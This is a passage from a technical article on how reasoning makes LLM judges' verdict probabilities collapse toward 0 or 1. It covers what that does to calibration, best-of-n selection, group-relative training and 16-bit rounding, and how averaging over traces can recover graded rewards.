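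For the second attempt, Xu returned to the original prompt, which requires a reasoning field followed by a verdict field. The program found the first token of the verdict, where the alternatives really are other verdicts. Over 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge had picked a side on a "conflicting" claim, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the judge reaches its decision in the reasoning field and the verdict token only repeats it.

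The judge may still have noticed the conflict. The probabilities appear to come from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In a separate experiment, the same model listed the evidence on each side before giving its verdict. It picked a side on 58 "conflicting" claims, and for 27 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. But Xu's first attempt, without reasoning, failed, so it gives no usable probabilities to compare with those from the second.

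### How early the judge commits

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models usually commit to an answer well before the last sentence of their reasoning, so a program that reads the judge's probability just before that sentence would usually read it too late. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems, cutting the reasoning off after each sentence, forcing the model to answer and recording its confidence.

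In the traces of one of these models, gpt-oss-20b, confidence tended to jump in a single sentence. The largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across the tasks, the largest jump came 43–68% of the way through the trace in gpt-oss-20b, and only 13–23% of the way through in Google's Gemma 4. Models often then hedged and rechecked their work, but this had little effect on the answer.

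Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning turned a wrong answer into a better one and raised confidence by at least 0.5, so their sample favours large jumps. Judging may also be more gradual than solving a problem, since a judge often weighs several merits and faults. Still, the results suggest that trimming the last few sentences of a trace won't restore a graded probability.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that the model commits even earlier. In its idealised account of "hypothesis lock-in", the language model draws an initial guess before it starts reasoning, and everything it then writes tends to agree with that guess. Scalena and colleagues' traces don't fit this account well, because many contain a confident intermediate answer that the model later drops. But Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that a model could already solve without reasoning,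 and an initial guess is most likely to survive on those problems.

### The probability without reasoning is a different quantity

Skipping the trace and using the direct answer's probability saves compute, but that probability may be a poor estimate of p. The two would match if the model were perfectly consistent, because its probability before reasoning would equal the average of its probabilities afterwards. A language model need not be consistent in this way. With a direct prompt, it computes the next token in a single pass and doesn't average over the traces it could have written. The two can be far apart, as with Mahan and colleagues' untrained judge, which barely beat chance until it reasoned and voted.

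Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the open model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, which doesn't change its weights. The comparison covered two model sizes and five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Reasoning reduced the share of problems the model got wrong more than half the time from 37% to 14%.

It also made the remaining errors more alike. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model. This chance rose in all ten comparisons, and again in all nine that Althoubi could repeat using only problems that both modes had answered wrongly at least twice.

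The decomposition splits up p(1−p) for a judge that reasons, but that total may be smaller than the direct judge's, so some uncertainty may disappear instead of moving from the token to the trace. If a direct judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and 19 out of 20 reasoned traces end in "A", the total falls from 0.24 to about 0.05. The reasoning may have settled a real question, or the traces may share the same mistake. Averaging over traces recovers the reasoning judge's p in either case, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct or recover the direct judge's 0.6.

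### How training can add to the effect

A judge's verdict probability can collapse toward 0 or 1 without any special training, as it did for Bai and colleagues. Two common training methods are likely to make the collapse worse, although the arguments below are inferred from what those methods reward.

The first is supervised learning on traces that state the label. Wang and colleagues trained GRAM-R² on explanations that another model had written to justify a label it already knew. A typical explanation ends by naming the preferred response, and the researchers discarded those that failed to give the label. The loss for each example is

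L = −log P(trace | prompt) − log P(label | prompt, trace)

If annotators prefer "A" 70% of the time in a group of similar pairs, a direct judge minimises its loss by giving "A" a probability of 0.7. But if every trace contains its label, the judge can predict the label perfectly by copying it, and the second term is lowest when the judge gives that label a probability of 1. The judge can then match the 70–30 split only through the first term, by writing traces for "A" 70% of the time. In principle, this training can therefore leave p intact while pushing q to 0 or 1.

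In practice, some of the split may also disappear. GRAM-R² learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data, taking a majority vote over several runs and dropping labels whose probability falls below a threshold. The vote turns a 70–30 split into a single label, and the threshold tends to remove close cases.

Reinforcement learning that pays only for a correct verdict puts pressure on p directly. Suppose that, given everything in the prompt, "A" is the right verdict with probability c. A judge that answers "A" with probability p earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its expected reward is

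cp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (1 − c) + (2c − 1)p

Whenever c is above 0.5, the average reward increases with p, so the best policy is always to answer "A". If c is 0.6, a judge that answers "A" 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while one that always answers "A" earns 0.60. This reward pushes the traces to agree even on close calls, so sampling more of them would reveal little. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the effect. Training on a likelihood that averages over hidden traces would remove the incentive, because that likelihood is highest when p equals c.

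The closest test is Welch and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason. On the photograph questions, the ranking score for answer probabilities was 0.525 for the ordinary model without reasoning, 0.241 when it was asked to reason, and 0.110 for the reasoning-trained version. The order was the same on visual mathematics. But on a set of expert-level questions, the reasoning-trained version scored 0.357, while the ordinary model scored 0.123 with reasoning. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two versions were trained separately, and neither was used to judge responses.

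### Collapse is not the same as overconfidence

Collapse means that the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, while overconfidence means that they are more extreme than the judge's accuracy justifies. Either can occur without the other. For example, a judge that gives only probabilities of 0 or 1 and is always right would be perfectly calibrated.

| Probability of the chosen verdict | Verdicts that are correct | Collapsed? | Overconfident? |
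|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 every time | 99% | Yes | No |
| 0.99 every time | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Spread from 0.6 to 0.9, average 0.75 | 60% | No | Yes |
| Spread from 0.6 to 0.9, matching accuracy at each level | 75% | No | No |

The judge in the first row would be excellent for checking answers but could still be a poor source of rewards. If a policy writes eight acceptable responses to a prompt, the judge assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for each one, and the identical rewards give group-relative training no signal. Lowering all the probabilities to match the judge's accuracy would help in the second row, but the rewards would still be identical.

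Collapse can also make a judge overconfident even when its average probability is right, if the probability from one trace is treated as the average. If annotators split the same way as the earlier judge's traces, 7 to 3, the judge's marginal probability of 0.696 is almost exactly their 70%. But if its traces vary independently of the annotators' choices, a single verdict matches a randomly chosen annotator only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while the judge gives that verdict a probability of 0.99.

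Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning models are overconfident, as well as giving probabilities near 0 or 1. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning raised answer probabilities whether the answer was right or wrong. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) argues that the increase is especially large for wrong answers. Althoubi found that, for the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher answer probability could indicate a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on.

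The tiny differences that remain near 0 and 1 may still carry some information, and a developer might switch to log-odds to recover it. Bahuguna found a weak signal across different questions, with the odds for the chosen letter exceeding 22,000 to one in 82% of correct runs and 76% of incorrect ones, but detected no difference between correct and incorrect runs on the same question. Log-odds would make the gaps between runs on the same question look large without helping the developer tell which trace to trust.

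## Detecting the collapse and measuring its cost

To find out whether a judge has collapsed, a developer needs a few hundred prompts, several responses to each, and the judge's verdict probabilities with and without reasoning. The responses should come from the policy the judge will help train, because a judge can distinguish well between responses in a public benchmark but give nearly the same score to everything that policy writes. The same model should judge with and without reasoning, whereas Bai and colleagues' comparison used different models.

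### Checks to run on a judge

The spread of the verdict distribution is the most direct evidence of collapse. If the two verdicts count as 1 and 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.1 when p is 0.99 and 0.03 when p is 0.999. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is 1 bit, 0.08 bits and 0.01 bits for the same values of p. Standard deviation is the better measure for rating scales because it reflects the distance between ratings. An even split between ratings of 8 and 9 has the same entropy as an even split between 1 and 9, but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 4. A sharp fall in spread when the judge reasons indicates collapse, but it doesn't show whether the judge was right to become more certain.

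Very different judges can also have the same average spread. An average standard deviation of 0.05 could come from a judge that gives every verdict a probability of 0.9975, or from one that is certain about 90% of responses and undecided about the rest. The share of verdicts above 0.99 distinguishes the two, and a histogram does so better. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots the ratings from 1 to 10 that several judges gave to solutions of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, rated most solutions near 10. Those were written ratings, but the same plot works for probabilities.

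Commercial APIs make this harder because they return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. The limit was 20 in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) and 5 in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). After a collapse, the other verdict may be missing from the list. Its probability is then below that of the least likely token returned, and a program that treats it as 0 will compute infinite log-odds.

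The tie rate is the share of response pairs, within one prompt, that get the same written verdict or rating. It shows how much a developer loses by using only the text. *Auditing the Judge* describes a written yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit version of the underlying probability that produces many ties and loses most of the ranking information. But the tie rate is a poor test for collapse, because reasoning can lower it while also removing the information that would have broken the remaining ties.

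For a reward, the most relevant number is the variance among responses to the same prompt. Variance across a whole dataset can come almost entirely from some prompts being harder than others. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings lay between prompts and only 26% between responses to the same prompt. A histogram of all the ratings would have shown more spread than there was among the responses the judge had to rank. High variance within a prompt doesn't prove that the judge is good, since random scores would also vary.

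The last check is to sample several traces for the same response and count how often the verdicts differ. The temperature has to be above 0, or every trace will be the same. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) summarises the verdicts with vote entropy, which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. A 7–3 split gives 0.88 whether the probabilities behind the votes were 0.51 or 0.99, so vote entropy can't detect collapse by itself. It does show whether sampling more traces could recover a graded score. Low entropy doesn't mean the verdict is correct, because all the traces may share a mistake.

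Four invented judges show why one check isn't enough. Each judges the same four responses.

| Judge | Average standard deviation at the token | Verdicts above 0.99 | Chance that two traces disagree | Standard deviation between responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.44 | 0% | No traces | 0.22 |
| Direct, 0.7 for every response | 0.46 | 0% | No traces | 0 |
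| Reasoning, readings of 0.001 or 0.999 that average about 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.03 | 100% | 40% | 0.22 for the averages |
| Reasoning, 0.999 for every response in every trace | 0.03 | 100% | Almost 0% | 0 |

The judge that always gives a verdict probability of 0.7 hasn't collapsed, but it is useless as a reward because it scores every response the same. Of the two collapsed judges, only the one whose reasoning traces reach different verdicts on the same input still has a graded preference to recover.

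None of these checks can show whether a judge's uncertainty is justified, because they can all run without labels. If several people have labelled each item, a developer can compare the judge's probabilities directly with the distribution of human labels. Chen and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i and qᵢ is the judge's probability for it. If annotators split 70–30, a judge that gives the majority label a probability of 0.8 has a divergence of 0.03, and one that gives it 0.99 has a divergence of 0.78. Two of Chen and colleagues' four datasets have only five annotators per item, so each human share is a multiple of 0.2 and only the average divergence over many items is very informative.

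### Four judges with and without reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi ran the most complete test of how reasoning affects a judge's probabilities. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model built for evaluation. The judges compared 2,985 response pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all the human annotators agreed. A correct choice scored 1 and a tie scored 0.5.

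Each judge evaluated responses in three ways. In pointwise scoring, it rated one response at a time from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it received two responses together and rated each. In pairwise ranking, it chose the better of the two. For both pairwise methods, the judge received each pair in both orders. Each prompt had two versions, one for a short explanation followed by the judgment and one for the judgment alone.

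The researchers then took both the mode and the mean of each result. The mode is the most likely verdict, which is what greedy decoding outputs. The mean weights every possible verdict by its probability, as in the expected ratings of direct RLAIF. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, where each case combines one judge, one way of asking, one version of the prompt, and either MT-Bench or one of RewardBench's four categories. These cases share judges and data, so they are not 120 independent tests, but the advantage was large in some cases. When neither judge reasoned first, using the mean instead of the mode for pointwise scoring on RewardBench's reasoning questions raised accuracy by 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 17.1 for Llama.

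Reasoning narrowed the distribution in every comparison Wang, Zhang and Choi measured. The table gives average standard deviations, with verdicts rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Judge and way of asking | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pointwise scoring | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
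| GPT-4o, pairwise ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama, pointwise scoring | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama, pairwise scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama, pairwise ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

The degree of collapse varies widely between judges. In pairwise ranking on RewardBench, GPT-4o's 0.002 is equivalent to giving every chosen verdict a probability of 0.999996. Llama's 0.215 is equivalent to a probability of about 0.95, which still leaves room for gradations.

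When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean, the judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of the 40 scoring cases. Pairwise ranking was the exception. The figures below show overall RewardBench accuracy, also using the mean.

| Judge | Pointwise scoring, reasoning | Pointwise scoring, direct | Pairwise ranking, reasoning | Pairwise ranking, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
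| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

All three small judges needed reasoning to choose between two responses. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, far worse than guessing. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two texts takes a more capable model, so a small judge gains more from working through the comparison than it loses in gradations. Asking the judge to rate each response before comparing them recovered much of the lost accuracy, perhaps because the ratings act as a short intermediate step.

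In pointwise scoring, removing the judge's reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the rating distribution, but only 1.4 points when it was the mode. Most of the benefit therefore came from information in the probabilities, which developers miss if they read only the written rating. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs without reasoning and 13% with it. On those tied pairs, the mean picked the right response 72% of the time without reasoning and 64% with it, so reasoning left less information for breaking ties.

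Accuracy can also fail to show the collapse. In pairwise ranking on MT-Bench, reasoning cut GPT-4o's spread from 0.114 to 0.012 but raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%. Squared error penalises confident mistakes, and GPT-4o's squared error in pairwise ranking was always lowest when it answered directly.

The experiment has limits that matter when using the verdict probability as a reward. It used only one reasoning prompt for each way of asking, which called for a brief explanation, and the judges generated a single reasoning trace with greedy decoding. None of the judges had special training for these distributions, apart from Prometheus's training as an evaluator, and nobody trained a policy on the results.

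### Newer judges

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that verdict probabilities in newer models rise above 0.999 when the judge writes its output in JSON, which agrees with Xu's result for a fact-checking judge. The small differences that remain can be misleading. When Qi and colleagues used the verdict's probability to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, three sizes of Qwen3.5 had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

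Newer studies disagree more about whether reasoning makes a judge less accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that thinking models were more accurate than non-thinking ones and less easily swayed by irrelevant features. When the researchers made responses wordier, the thinking judge kept its verdict 83.5% of the time and the non-thinking judge 73.9%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether a judge's separate ratings agreed with its direct comparisons. Removing the explanation made most judges less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, it made weaker models such as Qwen3-30B much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

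*Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that read images as well as text, found a similar pattern. Small models gained most from reasoning, and gains were larger for problems with a checkable answer than for open-ended writing. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL became slightly worse at judging open-ended responses when it reasoned.

These results conflict less with Wang, Zhang and Choi's than they appear to. The newer studies mostly score the judge's written verdict, and in the older experiment, dropping the explanation helped least when the written verdict was scored. Reasoning can improve the written verdict and still damage the probability. Today's stronger models may also gain more from a long reasoning trace than GPT-4o gained from a short explanation. A developer who wants a graded reward should therefore test the probability on the actual judge and not rely on accuracy rankings.

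### Ties in best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a tie for the top score means choosing at random among the tied responses. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top rating, the expected quality of the choice is their average, about 0.74. The judge may be right that all four are good, but choosing among them at random is no better on average than generating a single response.

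Landesberg measured how often a judge's ratings tie, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 rated four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of the 101 possible ratings. As a result, 66.5% of response pairs were tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the top rating.

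The usual test, the overall correlation between a judge's ratings and the reference scores, would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5's correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but most of that came from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge's choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

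To find out whether GPT-5 could tell the tied responses apart, Landesberg asked it to compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad response, which raised both shares. On 3,662 pairs that had tied in GPT-5's ratings but not in the reference scores, it now nearly always made a choice and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart responses that it had rated equally.

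Those ties came from written ratings. Token probabilities rarely tie exactly, so collapse creates a less visible version of the same problem. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9994 and 0.9996, the system picks the last one and the log shows no tie. That choice is random if the differences in the fourth decimal place are noise, but nothing is lost if they reflect quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are.

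A judge whose probabilities have effectively become yes-or-no verdicts also limits what extra samples can achieve. Let a be the probability that a response gets a "Yes", and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average quality of responses that get "Yes" and "No". If the system picks at random among the responses with a "Yes", or among all of them when there is none, the expected quality is

[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] μ₁ + (1 − a)ⁿ μ₀

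With a = 0.5, μ₁ = 0.8 and μ₀ = 0.5, this is 0.65 for one response, 0.78 for four and 0.80 for sixteen. It can never exceed μ₁. Once the system has found one acceptable response, generating more doesn't help. If the judge could rank acceptable responses, the system would keep finding better ones.

### Small differences in group-relative training

In GRPO, tightly clustered rewards barely affect training unless the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. The table compares the same four collapsed probabilities with four widely spaced ones.

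| Spaced reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division | Collapsed reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 | 0.9990 | −0.0003 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 | 0.9992 | −0.0001 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.9994 | 0.0001 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 1.34 |

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, the policy learns as much from a reward difference of 0.0006 as from one of 0.6. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator also matters now, because the collapsed group's standard deviation is only 0.00022. A constant of 0.0001 reduces the group's largest advantage from 1.34 to 0.93, while a constant of 0.000001 hardly changes it.

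Whether division recovers a real signal or amplifies noise depends on how stable the probabilities are. Suppose an irrelevant change, such as different wording in the trace, shifts the judge's log-odds by 0.3. A probability of 0.9993 then moves by about 0.0002, the entire gap between neighbouring responses in the collapsed group. The same shift moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.07, about a third of the gap in the spaced group. Division gives both groups equal weight, although the collapsed group's ranking is much less reliable.

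*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument with a simple model in which each reward is a true quality f plus noise with variance τ². The group's variance is roughly Var(f) + τ². When the responses are close in quality, most of that variance is noise, and division scales the noise up to full size. In the paper's experiment, which trained Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary discriminative reward model, removing the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its score on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. In mathematics with exact rewards of 0 or 1, division made little difference. The reward model's scores were continuous and noisy but not collapsed, and division should do at least as much harm with a collapsed judge.

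*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the mean squared error of a prompt's estimated update when the update is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. If the noise stays the same and the standard deviation of the rewards falls to a tenth of its value, the bound rises a hundredfold.

Rewards of 0 or 1 are less exposed to this problem because their standard deviation can't be tiny without being exactly 0. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that, for groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation changes their relative weight by a factor of at most 1.51, while fractional rewards have no such limit. The paper trains a recommender on the share of people who named each item. With 40 people, an item named by one person can earn the same advantage as an item named by all of them.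 One training run with fractional rewards and division broke down after about 850 steps. Another, on a different model and with a control on length, trained normally, and the paper calls the extreme amplification a worst case.

Sometimes the judge's score is only one part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the judge's score for a plan's quality by a reward for whether the plan worked when another model carried it out. It proves that if the judge gives every plan in a group the same score, the combined reward ranks them exactly as the execution reward would alone. The total reward can still rise as usual, so a developer who watches only the total won't notice that the judge's score no longer affects the ranking.

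### Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic

Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which can erase these small differences before they can affect training. The common bfloat16 format keeps 8 binary digits of precision. Its numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 (about 0.0039) apart, so the largest number below 1 is about 0.9961, and any probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. The older float16 format keeps 11 binary digits, which makes the steps eight times smaller.

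| Probability | In bfloat16 | In float16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9990 | 1 | 0.99902 |
| 0.9992 | 1 | 0.99902 |
| 0.9994 | 1 | 0.99951 |
| 0.9996 | 1 | 0.99951 |

In bfloat16 the four rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0. In float16 the advantages after division are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the policy learns to distinguish sharply between 0.9992 and 0.9994 but not at all between 0.9990 and 0.9992.

Adding artificial responses with a reward of 0 makes the advantages non-zero again but doesn't restore the ranking. When one is added to eight real responses that each have a reward of 1, the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* gives all eight the same advantage of 0.33.

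It is better to avoid the rounding. Floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1, so a small probability of "No" keeps precision that a probability of "Yes" near 1 loses. A program can also compute the log-odds as the difference between the two logits, and it should do this and all later steps in 32-bit arithmetic. This can't restore precision lost when the model rounded the logits themselves. In bfloat16, logits between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, and the resulting errors in two responses' log-odds can together be as large as the 0.22 difference in log-odds between probabilities of 0.9990 and 0.9992. Higher precision also preserves the judge's noise, not only its preferences.

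### Reward variance and learning speed

Razin and colleagues studied how reward variance affects training speed. They define it as the variance of the reward over the current policy's responses to a given prompt. When it is low, shifting probability from one likely response to another hardly changes the expected reward, so the gradient, which gives the direction of each training update, is small.

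A small gradient could in theory grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. The time needed for a fixed improvement, whether in the reward used for training or in true quality, is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance of the four collapsed rewards is a million times smaller than that of the four spaced ones, so if every prompt looked like this, the lower bound would be 100 times higher. The theorem assumes very small steps and exact gradients, and it doesn't include division by the standard deviation. It applies when collapsed rewards give almost no update.

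Razin and colleagues tested whether variance can matter more than accuracy. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and used an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. They then made a second version of this measure that ranked every pair of responses the same way but scored them closer together. The comparison also included five ordinary reward models, each trained on different data. The researchers put all the rewards on the same overall scale, so the differences in variance reflected how far apart each reward model scored responses to the same prompt.

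| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True measure | 0.256 | 100% |
| True measure with less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

True quality rose much more slowly with the low-variance version than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one ordinary reward model even worked better than the true measure. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance, which made a negative correlation with accuracy likely. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

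A reward model's accuracy still matters. With longer training, the policies trained on ordinary reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true quality could fall as they exploited the models' mistakes. In another test with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's reward the most, but did not produce the best policies because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also changed with the policy, so a developer should measure variance on responses from the policy being trained.

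The main experiment trained with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO with that division would enlarge the small updates, which should recover much of the lost speed if the ranking is perfect, as it was here. But a collapsed judge is unlikely to rank responses perfectly when their scores differ only in the fourth decimal place.

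### Why training with 0/1 rewards can still work

A serious objection to worrying about lost gradations is that some of the most successful reinforcement learning on language models uses rewards of exactly 0 or 1, from programs that check a mathematical answer or run tests on code. A fully collapsed judge gives much the same kind of reward. If binary rewards are good enough for mathematics, it isn't obvious why a judge needs anything finer.

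Training can tolerate some errors in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using the share of three tests passed as the reward, and deliberately corrupted the results. When they reversed every result in up to 20% of the eight-response groups, the final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score without errors. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and large from 40%. The uncertainty is wider than these differences, so 20% isn't a safe limit.

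Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. If e is 20%, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its strength. A judge that writes a separate trace for each response makes a different kind of error, giving one response the wrong verdict but not the others in the group.

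| Reward | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 |
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups reversed | 0.891 |
| 10% of responses reversed | 0.864 |
| 10% of individual test results reversed | 0.854 |
| 30-billion-parameter model predicts the results | 0.871 |
| 4-billion-parameter model predicts the results | 0.704 |

Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the small gaps are uncertain. The large gap between the two model-based verifiers suggests that a binary reward can work well with a good judge but lose much of its benefit with a weak one. In the artificial tests, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. If a judge instead made the same error every time, the policy could learn to exploit it.

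Sampling the traces makes a collapsed judge less harmful than its extreme readings suggest. Suppose two responses have marginal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 of a "Yes". With one trace each, only the better response gets a "Yes" 32% of the time, only the worse one does 12% of the time, and they tie 56% of the time. Over many updates, training still favors the better response. With greedy traces, each response gets the same verdict every time, so training can't favor the better of two responses that both get "Yes".

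The cost also depends on how often a whole group gets the same reward. If each response independently gets a "Yes" with probability s, the chance that a group of G is uniform is s^G + (1 − s)^G. For groups of eight:

| Probability of "Yes" | Groups with no training signal |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.70 | 5.8% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 92% |

Real responses to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so uniform groups are more common than in the table. Developers can choose mathematics problems that the policy solves about half the time, but on everyday requests a capable policy may earn a "Yes" almost every time.

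Errors do the most damage in those nearly uniform groups. If all eight responses are good and the judge wrongly rejects each with a probability of 5%, about 66% of groups give no signal. Every update for this prompt then comes from groups with wrong rejections, nearly all of which contain one or two. When there is one rejection and advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the rejected response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38.

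A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so a 0/1 reward can score it fully. But two acceptable answers to the wine-stain question can differ in how clear, complete and safe they are. If both get a "Yes", they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the better one, even when the judge makes no errors.

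## Sampling several traces, clamping and recalibrating

A developer can try three remedies without retraining a reasoning judge: averaging the verdict over several traces, limiting how extreme the probabilities can get, and fitting a correction to labelled data. Only averaging adds information about the response. The other two adjust probabilities the judge has already produced, so they can limit the damage from false confidence but can't separate responses that got the same score.

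### Averaging the probability over traces

Zhang and colleagues sample K reasoning traces for each solution, read the probability of "Yes" after each one and take the mean:

r(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | x, y, traceᵢ, question)

The paper calls this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The average is an unbiased estimate of the judge's marginal probability p for any number of traces K, which is 32 by default. On school mathematics, even two traces beat a single greedy trace for judges with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. On harder competition problems, a judge trained only on school mathematics raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6%. With 5 candidate solutions per problem, it matched the discriminative judge with 32.

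Part of that gain comes from reasoning rather than averaging. On college mathematics, a judge that wrote one trace per solution could already beat the discriminative judge.

Zhang and colleagues report scores for three wrong solutions. In one, the solver simplified an equation and got −23/2 where the correct term was −13. The discriminative judge gave this solution 0.827, while the average over traces was 0.438. The averages for the other two were 0.2498 and 0.0015. If every trace ended in a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the average over 32 traces would always be a multiple of 1/32, and all three averages are within 0.002 of one: 14/32, 8/32 and 0. The individual probabilities had therefore probably collapsed to nearly 0 or 1, and the averages varied with how many traces caught the mistake.

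### How many traces it takes

Suppose two responses have marginal probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, and every reading is close to 0 or 1. Each reading then has a variance of about p(1−p), and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / K] = √(0.45 / K)

The table shows what this means for the ranking, counting a tie as half a success.

| Traces per response | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking the better response higher | Traces for a group of eight responses |
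|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 55% | 8 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 66% | 64 |
| 32 | 0.12 | 80% | 256 |
| 180 | 0.05 | 98% | 1,440 |

Even with 32 traces per response, the standard error of the estimated difference is larger than the true difference of 0.10. Reducing it to half the true difference takes 180 traces per response. A direct judge would give each response a probability in one pass, though that probability might differ from the average over traces.

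Averaging the probabilities is never noisier than counting the verdicts, and it takes no extra compute if the program can read the probabilities. It helps less the further the judge's probabilities have collapsed toward 0 or 1. If p is 0.70, averaging needs 95% as many traces as counting for the same precision when each trace's probability is either 0.99 or 0.01, but only 57% as many when it is either 0.9 or 0.1.

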